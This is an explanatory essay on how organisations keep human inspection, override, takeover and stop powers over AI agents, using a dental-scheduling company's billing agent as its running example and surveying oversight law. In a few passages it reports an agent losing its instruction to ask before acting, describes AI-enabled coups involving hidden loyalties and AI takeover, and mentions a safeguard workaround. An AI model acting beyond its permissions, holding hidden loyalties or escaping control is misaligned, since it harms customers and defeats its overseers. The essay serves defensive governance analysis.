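She can also keep doing part of the real work. If she charges 20 of the 1,200 practices herself on the first of each month, at three minutes each, it takes her an hour. The gateway has to refuse the agent's charges for those 20, or they may pay twice. By doing this, she tests the real login, sees when the payment company changes its website, and has a reason to notice new exceptions such as the night run. She gets little practice in diagnosing faults, which the pilots did badly, so she would still need the drills.

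## Does human access make the system less safe?

An operator who charges 20 dental practices by hand each month has 20 chances to type the wrong amount, and a thief who steals her login can send himself refunds. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does, removing her manual access might make billing safer.

### Google's Zero Touch Production

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes Zero Touch Production, the company's years-long effort to stop people from changing its live systems directly. Engineers may make changes only through automation, through software that checks the change first, or through an emergency route that records what they do.

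Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by two Google engineers, describe the accidents they want to prevent. An engineer means to shut down a group of servers that has no users, but types the name of a busy one. Another writes a quick script to delete old data, and a mistake in it makes the script run on every machine. If each of n people has a probability q of causing a major outage, the probability of at least one outage is

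1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance (q) of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 1.4 percent for a team of 14 and 75 percent for 1,400 people. It would be 0.3 percent for the three employees who share the takeover duty at the scheduling company, so the argument against human access is much weaker for a small company that gives it to few people.

Google's engineers send risky commands through a program called the Tool Proxy. To stop a service, for example, an engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front. The proxy records the request, checks that she belongs to the administrators' group, and holds the command until a second person approves it. Then it runs the command and returns the result. The servers accept direct connections only in emergencies.

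Google estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or eased about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. To get this figure, its engineers decided which kinds of outage would count, applied those criteria to a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of past failures), and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were well above the cost of adopting the system.

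The 13 percent estimate depends on judgments about what would have happened, and Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on reliability, warns against reading such figures as guaranteed improvements. The estimate also leaves out the outages that engineers shortened by using direct access, which Google would have to count to know whether that access does more harm than good.

Google's practice is a poor argument for removing human access, because Google kept some. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) explains that automation can't handle every case, especially during an incident, and that an engineer with access can step in. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer can ask for temporary membership of the group that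 controls the service.

For its most sensitive services, Google (2024) requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is a lockout, when an engineer may log in to a machine alone. The keys for this login are stored offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google keeps a full transcript of the session.

An AI agent also differs from the automation that Google trusts. Most of Google's live systems run code that other engineers have reviewed. Czapiński and Wolafka argue that automation's mistakes are easier to correct than people's, because engineers fix a program once, while people keep joining and leaving the team. A correction to an agent may not last. Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost her instruction to ask before acting when its software compressed the conversation.

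Google's rules are a better reason to limit the agent than to shut out the operator. Czapiński and Wolafka want automation to have only the permissions it needs, to consult a safety check before it changes anything important, and to limit how fast it makes changes. The scheduling company could require the same of its agent and of the operator's everyday tools. But the checks can fail, as Facebook's audit program did in 2021.

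### When people overrule a correct decision

A person may choose the wrong command even if they type it correctly. Some of the best evidence comes from courts in parts of the United States, where judges can overrule an algorithm that advises them on whether to release defendants before trial.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a US city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

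Overrides can also introduce bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several places often overruled recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research finding that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

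But judges don't always do worse than the algorithm. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from a randomised trial of a risk score used in pretrial hearings. The judge's decisions had better expected results than the algorithm's recommendations, unless a bad outcome after release is considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The recommendations may have been too harsh. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, says that good studies in this field are scarce.

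The review also describes evidence from 62 judges on why a minority do better. When a program was given more information about the cases, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges may have been better at picking out the details that mattered. The scheduling company's operator has such a detail when she knows that a practice has promised a bank transfer. If she reactivates an account because the dentist sounded honest on the phone, she may do no better than the judges whose overrides were random.

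A poor record of overrides doesn't by itself justify removing the right to make them, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let q be the probability that an override is right, b the loss it prevents when it is right, and h the harm it does when it is wrong. An override is worth making if

q × b > (1 − q) × h, or q > h / (b + h)

Suppose that the agent suspends a dental practice's account. If the suspension is a mistake, it costs the company 900 euros, because the dentist may leave. If it is correct and the operator reverses it, the company loses 100 euros in unpaid fees. She should reverse the suspension whenever there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is a mistake. She would need to be more than 90 percent sure before granting a refund that would save 100 euros of goodwill if justified and lose 900 euros if not.

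To judge the operator's overrides, the company has to know what would have happened without them, and often it can't. Just as a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial, the operator never learns whether a suspended practice would have paid. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues dealt with this problem in a retail pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the price changes that managers proposed and compared those products with the ones where the change went ahead. The company could do the same with overrides of low-stakes decisions, such as when to send a payment reminder.

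It can also let people decide only the matters they know more about. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) discusses an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose buyers could overrule a program. It suggests letting the buyers choose which products to stock, since they hear things about the market that the program isn't given, and then having the program divide the stock among the shops. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) says a person may need the power to override when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. At the scheduling company, the operator would have to choose one of these two reasons and name the evidence, such as the email promising a transfer.

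### The fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

In some situations the machine should be able to overrule the person. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, are disoriented, or have passed out in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

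The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists activating only when necessary as a design requirement. In an early rescue described by Air Force Magazine, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before impact.

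Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. Both organisations helped develop the system, so the figures aren't independent, and somebody has to judge in each case whether the pilot would have recovered alone. There is little doubt in some cases, such as that of a trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, who lost consciousness in flight and survived because the aircraft pulled itself up.

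A pilot who is unconscious or hasn't seen the ground won't take over to prevent a crash. But the success of Auto GCAS doesn't support giving a machine authority over everything. It only prevents collisions with the ground, stepping in when waiting is almost certainly fatal, and the pilot flies the aircraft the rest of the time. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system even when it intervenes.

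Machine authority makes sense when harm would arrive before a person could respond, when sensors can detect the danger reliably, and when the automatic response does little damage if the alarm is false. For example, an aircraft that pulls up needlessly spoils an attack run, which is much less harmful than a crash.

A program can meet the first condition and still fail the others. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing programs that copied competitors until they asked $23 million for a textbook. Another error priced thousands of products at one penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000. The programs acted faster than any person could, but they didn't detect absurd prices. A fixed minimum and maximum would have prevented these prices.

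The scheduling company could put similar limits in its payment gateway and everyday billing tools to block a second charge to the same practice in one month, whether the agent or the operator sends the command. If the practice really does owe a second payment, a colleague could confirm it. The machine's authority to block the charge protects the customer from both the agent and the operator, and a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes.

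### Thieves, insiders and small groups

An override also gives power to anyone who steals it. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, documentation for a cloud database service, describes how an intruder with one administrator's account could turn off the second login check for everyone, or deactivate the customer's encryption keys, which would make all the data unreadable at once. Emergency accounts are especially good targets because they have high privileges and few restrictions.

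The danger may also come from the account's rightful holder, as in San Francisco, where Terry Childs shut out his colleagues. The rule that an agent must not be able to change human access should therefore also prevent any single person from removing everyone else's access.

The most serious form of this worry concerns governments and AI companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set it out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), and Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do that work, a small group that commands the systems needs far fewer people. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader or have a hidden loyalty that somebody built in. A group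 might also have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

Human override doesn't make a system safer if the danger comes from the person in control. An agent that always obeys its owner will carry out an order to charge every customer twice and send the money abroad. The employee who used to run billing might have refused or called the police. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related point about institutions that no longer need people's cooperation.

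Taking access away from everyone wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still write the agent's instructions and choose its model, with less supervision than before. It makes more sense to divide the power to see and stop what the agent does among people who don't answer to one another. Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to test those systems for hidden loyalties. In the discussion under the report, one participant adds that a group attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it easier for the AI itself to take power. The group would have to trust the AI with the work and couldn't have many people watch it, since most people would oppose the plan.

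The owner of the scheduling company could have the power to dismiss the operator but not to delete the payment company's log or stop his accountant from reading it. This is harder to arrange in a government or an AI company, where the people at the top may be able to replace the supervisors.

### How to limit the power to take over

Two-person approval protects against both theft and insiders. One person requests an action, and another who knows the work has to agree before it happens. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book, explains that approval works best for a narrow command, because the second person then knows exactly what she is agreeing to. She can easily check "Refund practice 318 by 90 euros", but if she approves "Give me full access to the billing account", she can't tell what the other person will do with it.

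The second person must also feel free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not want to reject a request from a manager who is standing at the desk. They suggest letting the approver report the case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals. Approval can also fail if an intruder who controls one company laptop takes over a second and approves his own request. To prevent this, Google requires confirmation on a well-protected phone for very risky operations.

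Approval can delay a takeover at night. If each colleague has a 70 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, and k colleagues can approve, the chance of reaching at least one is

1 − 0.3ᵏ

If each colleague is available 70 percent of the time, the operator's chance of reaching at least one is 70 percent with one colleague, 91 percent with two and 97 percent with three. This calculation assumes that colleagues are unavailable for unrelated reasons, so it overstates the chance when a single event, such as a company party, occupies them all. The operator should be able to stop the agent without anyone's approval, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. If she has to charge or refund customers and nobody answers, she can open the sealed emergency account and explain why the next day.

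Time limits on access reduce the opportunity for theft. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* gives the example of an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but has permission to change it at any hour. If he uses it for three four-hour sessions, he needs that permission for 12 of the month's 720 hours, or less than 2 percent. Google staff request temporary membership of a group with the necessary rights, which typically lasts less than a day. A thief with the administrator's password could also request access, so a time limit helps most when another person has to approve the request.

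An alarm alerts people that someone has used the emergency route, but they still have to find out what that person did. A log that records only that an administrator opened a session with full control gives them little information about what the administrator changed. Barrett and colleagues recommend small commands, each with its own log entry and a reference to a support case or incident. A program can then check that an employee who opened a customer's payment details was working on that customer's case. They also warn that if people use the emergency route every week, reviewers start to approve it by habit. After each use, someone should ask whether a safer everyday command could replace it.

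Permission to inspect a system and permission to change it should often belong to different people. A person who can issue refunds shouldn't also be able to delete the record of them. Inspection is less risky than control, but it still carries risk. Barrett and colleagues' example classification treats permission to read highly sensitive data as high-risk, and no one holds it permanently. At the scheduling company, all employees can see which practices have paid, but not the practices' bank details.

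Choosing who reviews emergency access involves a compromise between familiarity with the work and independence. A teammate knows why the operator issued 40 refunds on a Sunday, but may be her friend. An outsider is less likely to be, though Barrett and colleagues note that a paid auditor may want the company to hire him again. Google has teams review their own emergency access and has a central group look for break-ins across teams. A company with nine employees could have a colleague read every emergency session and pay its accountant to examine a few each year. The accountant should choose which ones and get the log directly from the payment company.

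### What is the access worth?

These safeguards cost money, so a company could spend more on human access than it gets back. Let p be the yearly probability that the company needs a takeover, S the loss that the takeover prevents, u the yearly cost of upkeep, m the yearly probability that someone misuses the access, and L the loss from misuse. The access pays for itself if

p × S > u + m × L

In an invented example, a firm larger than the scheduling company has a 2 percent chance each year of needing a takeover that would save $5 million, so the access is worth $100,000 a year. Upkeep costs $40,000 a year. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of misuse that would cost $4 million adds $20,000, which leaves the firm $40,000 ahead. If the chance of misuse is 2 percent, the total cost rises to $120,000, and the firm would be better off without the access. The firm breaks even when the chance of misuse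 is 1.5 percent.

| Invented case | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Keep the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of misuse | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| 2% chance of misuse | $100,000 | $120,000 | No |
| 2% chance, but a spending limit caps the loss at $1 million | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| $10,000 of extra safeguards cut the chance from 2% to 0.5%, but block 5% of necessary takeovers | $95,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

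The firm probably can't tell which of the first two rows describes it. If the yearly chance of misuse were 2 percent, the firm would still have an 82 percent chance of seeing none in ten years, compared with 95 percent if the yearly chance were 0.5 percent. A decade without misuse is therefore only weak evidence of which figure is right. The firm has more control over L, since it can set a daily limit on refunds or keep backups that the emergency account can't delete.

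Only the misuse that human access adds belongs in m, because a thief could steal the agent's credentials even if no person had access. If the firm tests its access so rarely that it is broken 12 percent of the time, the benefit falls from $100,000 to $88,000, because a failed takeover saves nothing.

The formula also assumes that the firm cares only about its average loss. But a $5 million loss might bankrupt the firm, while it could pay $120,000 every year without much trouble. The firm might then reasonably keep the access even in the second row, just as people buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout. If the $4 million loss from misuse is the one that would ruin the firm, the same reasoning could justify removing the access.

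### Three levels of access

For the scheduling company, the evidence favours broad inspection, narrow and reversible overrides, and takeovers that are rare and have a witness.

All nine employees could have read access to the list of charges, the scheduler and the agent's change history, with bank details hidden. They should not need a manager's permission to look, since an employee who answers the phone may notice a mistake before the operator does.

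The operator and two colleagues could have a few override commands, each affecting one practice. They could reactivate an account, delay a charge or issue a refund of up to 500 euros. Reactivations and delays would expire after 30 days unless someone renewed them. Refunds are harder to reverse, so any above 500 euros would need a second person. Every three months, the company could check how the overrides turned out and remove the power from any colleague whose overrides do more harm than good.

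A takeover gives one person control of the whole billing account, so it needs the strictest conditions. Once a colleague approves, the operator gets full access for eight hours, and the owner and the accountant receive an alert. The colleague stays on a call and reads each large change before the operator makes it. Access ends after eight hours, even if the operator has forgotten to log out. The agent's permission stays off until she restores it, so that the agent can't start charging customers again while she is asleep.

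## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws on AI rarely require anything like these three levels of access, so the scheduling company would have to adopt them voluntarily. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. It found that few require a way to carry on without an AI system, but it did not find that most require a way to stop one.

He found a binding stop requirement in seven of the 40. Another 13 are US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would raise the share with a stop requirement from 18 to 25 percent. None of the 40 requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

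The table sorts the main rules by what they would let people do. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US Congress.

| What people should be able to do | Binding AI law | Guidance and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system | EU AI Act: monitor a high-risk system and keep its logs | Australian Signals Directorate and partners: live monitoring, and logs that agents can't alter. CISA and partners: checks against other sensors |
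| Override a decision | EU AI Act: disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output | Australian Signals Directorate and partners: approve actions beforehand and reverse them afterwards |
| Stop the system | EU AI Act, and laws in South Korea and Vietnam | AI Kill Switch Act, NIST, the UK's NCSC, and the Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
| Keep the service running without the AI | None of the instruments that Perez surveyed | CISA and partners: return to conventional automation or manual work. NIST: plans for backup systems. AI Kill Switch Act: officials would have to consider requiring a backup |

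### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that its human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The overseer must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties may never apply to the scheduling company, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, and charging dental practices for software doesn't obviously fall into that category.

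Suppose a water company uses a high-risk AI system to control its pumps. Under the EU AI Act, the supplier has to provide a stop button. The water company has to assign someone to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. But the Act doesn't require the company to have another way to run the pumps. Article 15 comes closest, but it provides only that a system "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup plans.

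The words "safe state" could fill part of this gap. If a town runs out of water when the pumps stop, a halted system is arguably not in a safe state unless something else takes over. The supplier might then have to design a transfer to manual control. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so this is only one possible reading.

Perez criticises the duty to suspend for another reason. The water company has to judge whether the system is risky even when staff follow the instructions for use. But the supplier writes those instructions, and the Act gives the water company no independent way to find the risks. Perez would give companies that use such systems access to the supplier's test records. A water company with its own level gauges already has some independent evidence, though gauges can't show how the system will behave in new situations.

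The duty to provide a stop can also move to a company with less control over the system. If a business puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or modifies it substantially, it becomes the legal provider. The Act requires the original developer to cooperate with the new provider, but mainly to help prove that the system meets the rules. The new provider could be responsible for stopping a model that runs on another company's servers.

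Public authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but no authority has the power to stop the system directly. Companies must also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two to 15 days. In two days, an agent that charges a card every two seconds would make 86,400 charges, so someone at the company has to act long before a regulator can.

### Stop powers in Asia and the United States

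South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and no dedicated body organises its use.

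In Vietnam, developers and providers have to fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. They also require notice to users before a service ends, which gives people time to find a replacement but doesn't oblige anyone to have one ready.

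The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither gives the office that receives the reports any power to intervene. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and audits but doesn't mention halting an AI system.

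The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power. MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not enacted it by 4 October.

The bill would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. FindLaw says developers would also have to report such incidents and could face large fines. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch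 Act raises questions for CIOs* says the bill doesn't necessarily require a complete stop.

Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider requiring that customers' operations that depend on the AI be moved to a "backup system or an earlier version". No other American proposal in Perez's survey comes closer to a duty to keep operations running. But the duty would fall on AI developers, who could offer a customer an earlier model but could hardly run the customer's billing by hand.

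Two Californian proposals that did not become law also addressed the consequences of stopping a system. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act of 2026 would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying to a user who showed signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

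Any such power would work better on some models than on others. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that a switch-off order works fully only when a vendor hosts the model and can revoke access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. If the scheduling company ran its agent on such a model, the developer couldn't stop the agent. The operator could still stop it by withdrawing its permission at the payment company, because that control doesn't depend on who runs the model.

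### When someone else's stop reaches the company

A stop order against a developer can cut users off from an agent that is working properly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way around the models' safeguards. It used export-control law because it had no specific power to stop AI. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After the company trained a program to block the workaround, access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

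If the scheduling company's agent had run on Fable 5, the company could have been without the model for almost three weeks, which is longer than its customers can go without any one of the agent's tasks. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and many could have switched to another model. A company whose agent had used the same model for two years might find the switch much harder.

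This is a practical argument for a fallback, whether or not the agent makes mistakes. The fallback also matters to the authorities, because an official who knows that hospitals can't work without a model will hesitate to order a stop, even if the danger is real.

### Guidance that does ask for a fallback

Official guidance goes further than the law, but organisations don't have to follow it. The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends live monitoring, the ability to interrupt an agent during a task, human approval before high-impact actions, and ways to reverse actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, which is one part of the rule that an agent must not control human access.

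For failures, the agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others break, and a rollback to an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. Both keep an agent in charge, and the guidance contains no advice on running the system by hand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, where an interruption would presumably do little harm. The scheduling company has already gone beyond this advice by having an agent manage all of its billing, so it can't rely on the guidance for a fallback.

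The NCSC's August 2026 guidance also focuses on containment. An organisation could follow its advice on halting and isolating agents and still have nobody who knows how to do the agents' work.

In their December 2025 guidance on industrial control, CISA and its partners call for every process that uses AI to have failsafe mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. They advise operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety standard. They also advise operators to add the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and emergency procedures.

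The agencies advise plant owners to agree with suppliers, before buying a product, on when the owner can switch off its AI features. They also advise owners to ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A pump controller that can't run without its maker's cloud service has no fallback mode when the connection fails.

The choice between conventional automation and manual work is also useful for software companies. The scheduling company's emergency billing program would count as conventional automation because it needs no AI model. A person would still have to start it, check the result and handle exceptions.

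Industrial plants may have received stronger advice because stopping a plant is visibly dangerous and most plants had manual controls before AI. Even so, the document states that all actions under it are voluntary. NIST's advice to review plans for backup systems is also voluntary.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for the other 1,400. After removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, he had 1,213.

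In 972 of these cases, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

The 972 cases that make up the 80 percent include 340 in which someone had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, or 52 percent of all the incidents, there was no usable way to stop the system, although one would have been possible.

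Perez found that 506 of those 632 cases, or 80 percent, lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but courts continued to use it, and no institution had the job of suspending it. By contrast, the gap was technical when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping centre, because the robot had no means of recognising the danger in time.

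For agents, the missing element was usually technical rather than legal. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the gap was legal in only five of 35 cases. In the other 30, which involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system, there was no technical means of stopping the system. Only a handful of these cases involved agents like the one at the scheduling company, but they suggest that giving someone the right to stop an agent achieves little unless somebody has also built a way to do it.

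The overall figure also depends on how Perez classified harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms. He counted it as a legal gap because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. He acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of filtering such content in advance would classify many of these cases as technical. The two models' answers matched in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez has no agreement rate for the split between legal and technical gaps. He checked 24 of the harder cases where the models' answers matched and changed five.

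The database probably understates how often people stop systems, because a system that someone switched off before it did any damage is less likely to make the news. It also doesn't show how often people could have continued the work themselves, since the questions were about stopping.

### What older rules require

Even simple machines need more than a stop button. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and he later died. Rules for more dangerous equipment also cover who acts and what happens next. In a chemical plant, for example, an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so the law requires trained operators to shut the equipment down safely.

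Aviation law goes further by providing for a takeover. Under section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness rules, each pilot of a large aircraft must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot. The autopilot must also not create a hazard if a pilot overpowers it by pushing on the controls. These rules make sense because the aircraft has to keep flying and a qualified person is already in the seat. They depend on separate rules for training and licensing pilots.

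EU Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and a firm may still hold shares that are losing value, so the regulation also requires firms to plan how they will manage the orders and positions left open. The scheduling company needs a similar plan for what to do after it stops its agent halfway through billing.

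Existing rules on business continuity could have the same effect for AI. Perez examined American rules for health data, electricity networks and banks, and found that they cover emergency operation and recovery but don't require the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because a bank that has to recover from any serious failure of its systems presumably has to recover from the failure of an agent too. But if its recovery plan is to start another copy of the same agent, a fault in the underlying model will disable both.

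### Should the law require a way to carry on?

Perez argues that the law should require essential services such as hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when their AI is interrupted. Rules for each sector would set the minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The authority that can order a stop would also need its own plan for an interruption, so that it doesn't depend on a system it may have to shut down.

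One reason for such a duty is that a company doesn't bear all the costs of its own failure. The earlier test of whether access pays for itself counted only the company's own expected saving, p × S (the yearly chance of needing a takeover times the loss it prevents). If the fallback also saves everyone else a loss E, and its yearly cost is C, it is worth having for everyone together if

p × (S + E) > C

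Suppose a fallback costs the scheduling company 3,000 euros a year, and the company has a 5 percent chance of needing it each year. If needed, it would save the company 40,000 euros. The expected benefit is 2,000 euros a year, less than the fallback costs, so the owner doesn't buy it. If it would also save dentists 60,000 euros in lost appointments, the total expected benefit is 5,000 euros a year, and the company and the dentists together are worse off on average without it. A legal duty to have a fallback would correct this. The duty would also apply to every competitor, so a company couldn't win customers by saving money on its fallback.

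Dentists who use scheduling software could ask for a fallback in their contracts, and pay a little more for it, instead of relying on a legal duty. This works when customers understand the risk and can choose another supplier. Households can't usually choose another water company, and a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals' plans for an AI failure. The case for a legal duty is therefore much stronger for water and hospitals than for scheduling software.

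A duty could also do harm. It would cost a company with nine employees proportionally more than a large one. It would force some organisations to keep privileged accounts that a thief could steal. People can't come close to the normal service in work that depends on speed, such as blocking fraudulent card payments within a fraction of a second. Perez's defined minimum partly answers this last objection, because a bank could meet it with fixed spending limits and no human decisions.

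The hardest problem may be paper compliance, where an organisation writes a runbook, shows it to an inspector and never tries it. A law that required a fallback would also need to require a test, such as an hour of real operation without the AI each year, with the results open to the regulator. An inspector could then check how many patients a hospital treated or how many payments a bank approved during that hour.

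Perez also proposes limits on what an agent can do irreversibly, which would cost less than a full fallback. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between the agent's command and its final effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a database would keep deleted records recoverable for a while. He would exempt actions that are dangerous to delay. At the scheduling company, a one-hour delay on the monthly charges would give the operator time to notice that the agent was about to charge 300 practices twice and to cancel the second charges before any money moved.
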